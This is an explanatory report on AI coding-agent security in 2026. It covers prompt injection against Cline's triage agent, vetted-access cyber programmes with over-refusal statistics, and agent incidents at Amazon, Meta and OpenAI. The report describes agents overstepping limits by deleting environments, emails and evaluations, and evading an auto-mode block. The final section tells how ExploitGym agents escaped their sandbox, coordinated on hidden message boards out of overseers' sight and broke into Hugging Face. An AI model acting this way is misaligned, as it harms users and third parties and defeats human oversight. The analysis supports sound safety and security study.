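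The attack on Cline, a coding agent with about 90,000 npm downloads a week, used AI at a different point. Cline had set up a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could submit a report, and that the agent could run shell commands while analysing it. An instruction hidden in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The agent had limited access to the repository, but it shared stored files with the process that published new releases, so an attacker could use those files to reach the publishing credentials.

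The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and received no response. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure on 9 February, but when it tried to replace the exposed npm token, it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token, which was still active, to publish an altered version of Cline. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker had exploited the weakness Khan found, though their identity and purpose were unknown.

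The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without asking the user, and did nothing else. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and its background service didn't start. Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The unwanted installation was still a serious failure, since the same token could have been used to deliver something harmful.

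The AI agent mattered more at Cline than an agent did at Nx because it provided a route to the token. Both attacks started with a title that a stranger had typed into a public form. At Nx in 2025, a conventional script ran the title as a command, while at Cline an AI agent could read it as an instruction. A programmer can fix the script by making it treat titles only as text, but David C of the National Cyber Security Centre explained that no equivalent fix exists for a language model. The safe choice is to keep an agent that reads strangers' messages away from anything that leads to a publishing credential.

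### What registries and coding tools have changed

After the 2025 attack, Nx began requiring a person to confirm each release and replaced long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release only from an approved automated process. Cline made a similar change in 2026, after its own incident. Trusted publishing did not stop the TanStack attackers, who took over the approved process itself. Their 84 malicious package versions carried valid proof of origin, and developers had no way to distinguish them from legitimate releases.

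Package installers have also become more restrictive. In June 2026, GitHub (2026), which runs npm, announced that npm's installer would stop running packages' installation scripts unless a project explicitly allowed them. The new version came out on 8 July, according to Robert. The alternative installer pnpm had blocked such scripts since January 2025, and in April 2026 it began waiting 24 hours before accepting a newly published package.

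Both changes address weaknesses in these cases. The malicious Nx packages and the altered Cline release relied on installation scripts, and both were withdrawn within a day. But editor extensions don't depend on npm's installation scripts, so the change involving those scripts would not have stopped the attacks through Amazon Q, Trivy or Nx Console.

Attackers have also adapted. *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) describes a self-spreading attack that appeared less than a month after npm's change. It altered the settings of code editors and AI agents so that its code would run when a developer opened a project or began an AI coding session. SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes another attack, which used 19 packages with names similar to those of real packages. It stole keys for AI services and connected a malicious MCP server to give the victim's assistant access to an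 attacker's tools.

Coding tools now have some defences against harmful project settings, but these often depend on a decision by the user. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins that could allow a malicious project to run commands automatically. The attack worked only if the user had agreed to trust the project, and AWS has since fixed the flaw. A developer who opens unfamiliar projects every day has to decide whether to trust them far more often than someone who works on a single project.

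Claude Code's change to auto mode offers little help if malware can start a separate session in bypass mode. An employer's ban on bypass mode should block the kind of request the Nx malware made. A freelancer can set up the same restriction, but has to know about it and give up bypass mode in their own work.

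## Vetted users who get models with fewer refusals

The public versions of AI models sometimes refuse to help security analysts take apart malware like the code in the Nx packages. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that the company's filters may interrupt malware analysis and the testing of exploits (working methods of attacking a flaw). AI companies now run vetted-access programmes for people whose work is affected by such refusals. They check who the applicants are and what work they do, then relax some misuse safeguards for those they approve.

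### Why filters refuse legitimate work

A request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a developer who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company's restrictions have hindered good-faith work. Both can word the request identically, so a filter based only on the conversation has to block both or help both.

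Refusals can affect ordinary work. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes Claude Code refusing a request to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, product head Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative and might route some legitimate security work away from the model. Two months later, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported high refusal rates for many defenders across the leading models. These accounts show that the problem exists, but none includes a figure for how much work it affects.

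Biologists have the same difficulty. Anthropic's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could also help someone cause harm. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the biology filter "sometimes comically" broad. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers and offers a less restricted service, but only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

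### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its security programme as a pilot in February 2026. By April the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026). In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and it has since counted thousands of defenders in its 2,000 approved organisations.

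Blue covers common defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Individuals can apply if they are at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Since 1 October, OpenAI has also required them to have a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Organisations must describe their security work and supply information that OpenAI can verify. Only organisations can apply for Red, which covers more advanced work, such as authorised attacks on a company's own systems.

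The tiers relax both OpenAI's filters and the models' own refusals. At its launch, Blue gave members GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber filter, though eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that the model could still refuse some requests. Red adds models that OpenAI trained to refuse less. An early model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 rather than more capable, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be more capable as well.

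Other safeguards stay in place. In May, OpenAI said it still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. Approval doesn't exempt them from data retention. In the Codex app, reduced refusals stay off until the user turns them on, so a member's everyday requests get the standard safeguards.

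By late November 2026, approval for Blue no longer guaranteed fewer refusals on new models. OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol unless the customer has Red. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check and still get the same refusals as the public on OpenAI's newest models. For GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, OpenAI requires separate approval even for organisations with Red and accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

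### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company decided not to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it for defensive security work, as could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic described the partners as carefully vetted but published little about how it had checked them.

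Glasswing is the clearest example of a company replacing content filters with checks on who the user is. Anthropic monitored what partners did with the model but blocked nothing as a result. The model's system card describes classifiers that detected three kinds of request: those with almost no innocent use, such as building a computer worm; those with some innocent uses but the potential for serious harm, such as developing exploits; and those that were mostly innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic planned to block the first kind and much of the second in public models with strong cyber skills.

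In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more member organisations. Anthropic then released the next model in two forms: Fable 5, which had filters and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had the relevant filters lifted and went to a few trusted partners. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the government approved. On 6 October, the company opened applications for three tiers of access and began moving Glasswing members to the highest one.

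| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

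According to the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals need government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, organisations must also provide evidence of expertise, such as professional certifications or an accreditation, and attest that they carry out background checks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

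Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, so someone with a passport and a paid personal plan can apply for a newer Mythos model than the one Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The safeguards that Anthropic relaxes depend on the tier, and filters may still block approved work.

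All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology filter still applies to approved security researchers. Anthropic normally keeps members' data for 30 days and has people review automated safety flags. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the models without data retention, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong.

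### The case for vetted access

OpenAI argues that the danger depends on the user as well as the model, and that it isn't appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also expects capable models to become widely available from other companies, including models that anyone can download. If so, refusing defenders would do little to stop attackers. An identity check shows the company who is asking, which a filter can't determine from the request. It also makes it easier to hold users to account, though it can't show what they intend to do.

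The best evidence that defenders can use the capability comes from Glasswing, whose first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. But this figure counts flaws found rather than fixed, and nobody has shown how many the same organisations would have found with a public model. In a test on 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% and Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 reproduced 67%. The partners could therefore probably have found many of the 10,000 with the older model, although the flaws that are hardest to find may be the most valuable.

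Vetted access also involves more central decisions than OpenAI's argument suggests. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic now considers where an applicant operates, whether someone could compel the applicant to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria address reasonable concerns about misuse, but they mean some organisations with systems to defend won't get the tools.

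### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg News reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed that they gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

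Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group got in partly through the access of one member, who worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic. The group used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. The other press reports are all based on Bloomberg's, and Anthropic did not confirm every detail in its statement. The company doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

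If the report is accurate, the weak point was one of Anthropic's suppliers, not a Glasswing partner. The incident is little evidence of how well Anthropic vetted its partners, but it shows that vetting them doesn't secure every route to the model. After two weeks, monitoring still hadn't ended the access. Anthropic's classifiers looked for cyber misuse, so they may have had nothing to flag when people avoided it.

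### What a stolen or shared account could do

The main argument against vetted access is that one stolen or shared account gives an outsider more capability than an ordinary account would. External testers ran an early snapshot of Mythos Preview against a simulated corporate network, and it completed an attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The results indicate that the model could attack a small, poorly defended company network without human help. It did not complete a simulation of industrial control systems or find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox. In April, a stolen account would probably have been most dangerous to organisations with weak security.

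To reduce this risk, OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with physical keys. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, points out that these keys make a compromised account harder to create and resell. But a key protects only the sign-in, so it can't stop malware from using a session that the specialist has already opened, or stop a member from letting a colleague use the account.

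API keys are another weakness, because a program can use one without anybody signing in. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access accepts API keys that last up to seven days, and after that it will accept none. The leaked tokens in the Nx attack showed that a week is plenty of time for a thief to use a stolen key.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. In its notice, OpenAI didn't say whether the fault had let in anyone who didn't qualify. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, so people can get reduced safeguards because their employer passed the check.

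Neither company appears to have published how often vetted accounts misuse their access. The case against these programmes is therefore based mostly on what someone could do with a stolen account, and on one reported intrusion that isn't known to have harmed anyone. Both companies still keep some filters for vetted users, which suggests they don't consider an identity check enough on its own.

### What changes for the users themselves

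These programmes relax safeguards against misuse but not protections for users, so approved specialists can keep their permission prompts and sandbox. Their account security is stricter than ordinary users', which protects their own data as well as the public. In this respect, vetted users are better protected than most people, contrary to the claim that power users are the least protected.

The stricter rules have drawbacks. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key for an OpenAI account with this protection may lose the account permanently. Data retention can be a problem for specialists who handle details of unpatched flaws, because the AI company also holds a copy of those details.

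Early access can also expose users to a model's mistakes before the company has finished training it. Some outside pilot users had versions of Mythos Preview from before some of Anthropic's most effective safety training. When Anthropic used such versions itself, they searched for credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. One acknowledged that a block by Claude Code's auto mode was appropriate, then tried to get around it, but a second block stopped the attempt. Another was asked to end one evaluation but took down similar evaluations belonging to every user.

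Anthropic reports no such incidents among pilot users, and it found these versions less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. But it warned that a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and that people tend to supervise a reliable model less closely. Pilot users may therefore have had fewer but potentially worse accidents than users of Opus 4.6.

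## AI company staff and their own agents: Amazon, Meta and OpenAI

Employees of AI companies use the agents their employers sell, and sometimes agents or models the public can't get. Unlike freelancers, they work under a security department that can set rules and review what their agents did. They still have accidents, such as those Anthropic logged among its own staff. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI have also described their staff's experience with agents, though Amazon and Meta did so in response to press reports.

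### The deleted environment at Amazon

AWS launched the coding agent Kiro in July 2025, and both its customers and its own engineers use it. That December, engineers let Kiro change a live system, which led to a 13-hour interruption, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times for an article in February 2026. The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud services. Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder reports that the interruption affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

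Two protections could have stopped the deletion. Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and AWS engineers normally need a second person's approval for such changes. But employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions, and that nobody had required the second approval. One senior employee said the engineers had let the agent fix a problem and did not intervene, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

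Amazon replied a day after the article appeared. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It had told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

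The two accounts are mostly compatible because they explain different parts of the event. Amazon's account explains why the deletion was possible. A narrower role would have blocked the command, whether it came from Kiro or from a person. The Financial Times's account explains why the command was given. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal repair for a test copy, but an engineer who knew that customers depended on the system would probably have tried something smaller first.

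Neither account makes clear whether Kiro asked for authorisation before this deletion. Kiro may have asked and the engineer approved a harmful action, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did, or it may not have asked, possibly because the engineer had turned the prompts off. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well Kiro's prompts work.

Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would let anyone check. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that Amazon's leaders acknowledged at a meeting in March 2026 that "gen-AI assisted changes" were disrupting its main retail business. This is a brief secondhand report about another part of the company, but it makes the coincidence somewhat harder to believe.

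Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about a second disruption, which three employees linked to Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error caused both incidents and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. A day later, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the disruption was limited to something Amazon doesn't count as part of AWS, but someone who read only the later statement might conclude that there was no second disruption.

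GeekWire noted that the dispute raised the question of who or what is responsible when an agent causes an outage. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and added staff training. This remedy works whichever side is right, because a second reviewer can catch an engineer's mistake or an agent's, and can also notice when someone's role gives more access than the job needs.

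The Kiro case provides only limited support for the claim about power users. AWS had a protection for risky changes, but it was missing when an agent made such a change under an engineer's authority. However, an outside customer would have had the same authorisation prompt by default, and a small company might have had no second reviewer. The AWS engineers had less protection than they should have had, but probably no less than Kiro's other users.

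AWS staff may also have had less choice about using agents than customers. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. Such a target weakens the argument that power users accept the risks freely, even though it doesn't require anyone to skip a review.

### Wrong advice on Meta's internal forum

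In March 2026, an agent at Meta helped cause a security incident without changing any technical settings itself. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which had seen the incident report.

The answer was wrong, and when an employee acted on it, engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they weren't authorised to view. Landymore reports that this lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports over two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale.

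Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson emphasised that the agent had only answered a question. A note at the bottom of the post identified it as a bot's, and the reply from the employee in the thread showed that they knew this. The spokesperson added that the engineer who followed the advice could have avoided the problem by knowing better or making other checks.

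A person changed who could see the data, but the agent also acted when it posted on the forum without approval from the engineer who started it. With a permission prompt, that engineer could have read the answer before colleagues relied on it, but might still have missed the error. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the tool had a prompt that failed or had none.

In its comment about knowing better, Meta expects a lot of expertise. People ask technical questions because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to recognise a wrong one. ITPro's account suggests that the person who followed the advice was the one who had asked. If so, that person may have been an excellent engineer but a beginner at this task.

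Like OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels, the note identifying the bot informed the reader but didn't stop anything. A check on the change itself would have been more dependable. For example, Meta could require a second person to approve any change that lets more people see user data. This would also catch mistakes caused by bad advice from a colleague or an outdated manual.

The wrong answer alone doesn't support the claim, because ordinary users also get wrong advice from chatbots. The answer led to a serious incident because the person who followed it had the authority to expose other people's data. The unapproved post is better evidence, because the agent had enough access to publish on its own. The people at risk were users of Meta's products, who had no part in these decisions.

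### An alignment director's inbox

A month earlier, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had lost email to her own agent. Her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, the open-source program that the altered version of Cline had installed on developers' machines.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives the director's account. She asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It then deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer hosting it and end all its processes.

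Yue traced the failure to compaction, which condenses a long session and can also make Claude Code lose the limits a user has set. The size of her inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction to wait.

As a precaution, Yue had tried the arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox and had deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive. But the test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that caused the failure. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident.

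Her expertise seems to have been most useful afterwards, when she had to explain what had gone wrong. Before the accident, it may have hurt as well as helped, because careful testing gave her a reason to trust the agent with her real inbox. Similarly, Anthropic's data on Claude Code show that experienced users approve more actions automatically. But this is a single case, and it became famous because of her job. Her post got close to 10 million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Alignment researchers whose agents handle their inboxes without trouble don't get that attention. The case therefore shows that expertise isn't enough to prevent such accidents, but it doesn't show that experts do no better than other people.

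Read-only access would have protected Yue's email better than an instruction. She wanted only suggestions, so the agent needed to read her email but not delete it. With read-only access, it could have lost her instruction without doing any damage. After the accident, the agent told her it had saved a rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than something said in conversation, but the agent could still fail to follow it.

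Ahmed also quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who asked how people can know that agents are properly hardened if Meta's head of AI safety has problems with one. She said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, which goes further than Yue's account. Crawford was more broadly concerned about "accountability laundering", in which companies avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm. Amazon and Meta did almost the opposite after the incidents involving their staff, clearing the AI and blaming an employee. Either explanation can distract from the system's design, which let one mistake go so far.

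Yue was using OpenClaw on her own computer, where Meta's internal controls don't appear to have applied. She was in much the same position as a freelancer, with wide access, no administrator, and a written instruction as the main protection. Her case supports the claim because of that position, not because she worked for an AI company.

### Employees who test Muse

Meta's staff also try out products on their own phones. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 2026) described internal posts about Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched that September. Employees had received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and products they hadn't ordered. One man who used Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing received two bank balances, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared they belonged to somebody else.

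*This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that the random messages, including the balances, were hallucinations, or false content made up by the model. A member of Meta's AI team blamed built-in prompts that were supposed to engage users between sessions. In these cases, the agent frightened its users but doesn't seem to have leaked anyone's data.

Another complaint involved real data. Muse reminded an employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she was sure she hadn't given it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. A Meta spokesperson said Android users have to opt in to this. The two statements conflict unless the colleague was using a version that worked differently from the public one.

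That is possible, because the spokesperson also said that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, with some functions unavailable elsewhere. Meta tests products on its staff partly to get feedback for building privacy safeguards, so some protections may reach the public only because employees went without them first. Working at an AI company can therefore leave someone less protected than a customer.

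It is also a normal way to develop software, and employees know they are testing something unfinished. But the woman's sister had not agreed to test anything, and her message was on the phone too. Since the employee and public versions differ, the posts are weak evidence of what Muse's public users experienced. The app had been downloaded more than 10 million times by then.

### OpenAI's rules for staff who use Codex

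OpenAI's rules for its own employees are the strongest evidence in this group against the claim. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two ways an organisation can control Codex. A requirement is a limit that users can't override. A managed default is a starting value that users can change during a session, but it returns the next time Codex starts.

In May 2026, OpenAI published the settings its staff work under and made the most important ones mandatory. The table compares these settings with the defaults for an individual customer.

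| | OpenAI staff | Individual customer by default |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Compulsory | On, but the user can turn it off |
| Web search | Cached pages only | Cached pages, but the user can switch to live ones |
| Network access for commands | Expected sites allowed, some sites blocked, unfamiliar ones need approval | Blocked until the user approves a request or opens access |
| Control of these settings | Central, and staff can't override it | The user |
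| Log export | On, including the text of the user's requests | Off |

On the first day, a new customer and an OpenAI engineer have fairly similar protection, since both work in a sandbox with cached search. The customer has slightly less network access, because OpenAI has approved some sites for its staff in advance. The bigger difference is that the customer can choose full access from a menu in the app, according to OpenAI's sandbox guide, while an OpenAI engineer under these rules doesn't have that option.

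Suppose an OpenAI engineer and a customer each ask Codex to repair a program, and the repair needs a download from an unfamiliar site. Codex can edit the project folder freely but needs approval to connect to the site. At OpenAI, the request can go to Auto-review, which may approve it if the risk is low. If the interruptions continue all afternoon, the customer may tire of them and turn off all the limits. The engineer has to work within the limits or ask the people who manage them to allow the site.

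OpenAI has also tried to make the limits less annoying. It automatically adds known development folders to the sandbox and lets common harmless commands run outside it without approval. These exceptions give Codex more freedom than a strict sandbox would, but they probably make the compulsory one easier to tolerate. OpenAI's rules can also block particular dangerous commands or require approval for them.

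Codex also has to keep its sign-in details in the operating system's secure store, and staff have to sign in through OpenAI's company workspace. The workspace requirement stops employees from using personal accounts to avoid the company's controls, and it puts Codex's activity in the company's records.

The logs cover the user's requests, approvals, tool results and any blocked connections. An ordinary security alert might show that Codex had changed a file, but not whether anyone had asked it to. With these logs, OpenAI's security staff can check what the employee requested and tell an agent's mistake from an attack or from expected behaviour. This gives employees more protection, but it also reduces their privacy. If a customer turns on log export, OpenAI hides the text of requests unless the customer chooses to include it.

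Companies that buy Codex can impose the same kinds of requirements on their own staff. If they distribute the requirements through OpenAI's servers, delivery is best-effort, so a session may occasionally run without them. OpenAI also stores rules on its employees' machines, which makes such a gap less likely. A freelancer could install a local rules file too but, as the machine's administrator, could remove it at any time.

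OpenAI wrote the article partly to show other companies that Codex is safe to adopt, and the article includes no outside confirmation that every team follows the rules. It also says the company tests different configurations for different teams. The rules cover coding work and don't necessarily apply to research evaluations, in which staff may remove safeguards on purpose. For everyday coding, though, the rules are hard to reconcile with the claim that power users are the least protected. These employees have wide access to valuable systems, and on these points OpenAI gives them less freedom to lower their protection than it gives its customers.

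### What OpenAI's monitoring found

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises figures the company released in March. After a session ends, a separate AI model reads the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning, and completes its check within 30 minutes. It looks for actions that don't fit the user's intent or the company's rules, and gives any suspicious session a category and a severity level. People review the serious cases.

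In five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. The system flagged every case that employees had reported, and some that nobody had reported.

In one case, an agent was denied access to something and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged these workarounds, and changed the instructions. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. An individual developer could hardly have learned as much as OpenAI did from its monitoring, because the developer would have seen only one strange session.

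The alerts don't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor misses in real work. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 alerts were real. The monitor would have missed about 56 cases if it catches nine in ten, or 4,500 if it catches one in ten, and the published figures are consistent with either. The monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

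The comparison with employees' reports is only partly reassuring. It shows that the monitor flags what people notice, but both may miss an action that looks normal and causes harm later.

The absence of alerts at the highest level also doesn't mean that no agent caused serious harm. OpenAI reserves that level for rare and serious forms of misalignment, such as an agent that schemes consistently against its users. An agent that deletes a database because it misunderstood a request might not qualify, however damaging the deletion.

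Because this monitoring reviews sessions after they end, it can't prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but it can limit further damage and help the company fix the cause. OpenAI said that faster reviews would make the system more useful and could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. Auto-review already does this for some actions.

The monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of the agents' activity, mostly in custom or local setups. Even that share could amount to many sessions, since 0.1% of 20 million, for example, is 20,000. The people with custom setups probably include some of the company's most advanced users, so the claim may hold for a small group within OpenAI even though it fails for most staff.

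Later events showed why the March figures were not conclusive. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff encountered new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused their access and used the failures to build new tests. It said that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Employees encountered these failures before any customer could, much as Meta's staff did with Muse, but OpenAI was also monitoring the model closely enough to withdraw it. In October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the company disclosed further incidents during internal coding tasks, none of which it gave its highest severity rating.

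Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI systems, also found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not verified the fixes. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reported extending its monitoring to every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

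## OpenAI's internal evaluation and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's coding agents, but it wasn't monitoring the test, and the agents ran without safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products. After the intrusion, OpenAI extended its monitoring to evaluations.

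### Why capability tests run without safeguards

A company tests a model's hacking ability to learn how much harm the model could do if somebody got past its safeguards. If the safeguards are on during the test, any task that a filter blocks or the model refuses counts as a failure, even if the model could have completed it. Suppose a model can solve 600 tasks but refuses to attempt 400 of them. With refusals on, it would score 200. The company might then release it with weak safeguards, and anyone who got around the refusals would have a tool that could solve three times as many tasks as the company expected.

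OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve hidden data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company runs this test without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, to estimate the most a model can do. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account of the incident that it had also reduced the models' refusals. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

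The need to measure capability explains why the filters and refusals were off, but not why the agents also lacked the production system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model how to behave), Auto-review, and the monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. These safeguards mostly protect users, but here they would have protected OpenAI from its own agents. The only remaining safeguards were the sandbox, which had no direct internet access, and ordinary security monitoring.

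### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came during training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. The task depended on online files, but the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through an internal service that agents used to install software packages. It failed, but accidentally left a file there.

Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the service became a message board. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

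On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool alerted staff the next day, after agents had scanned the internal network. The staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

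The agents kept going until their activity overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had administrator control. It took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found and started a clean copy, which also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

The leaders responsible for this response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the communication mattered, according to OpenAI, even though other staff had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI therefore repaired the package service without addressing the agents' tendency to look for flaws in it. The existing monitor had worked, but its warning hadn't reached the people who needed it, so a better monitor would not have solved this problem by itself.

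### The intrusion and the slow discovery

On 8 July, agents found new flaws in the package service, regained internet access and set up another message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of what they did there. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI gave them access to its records. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the board, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

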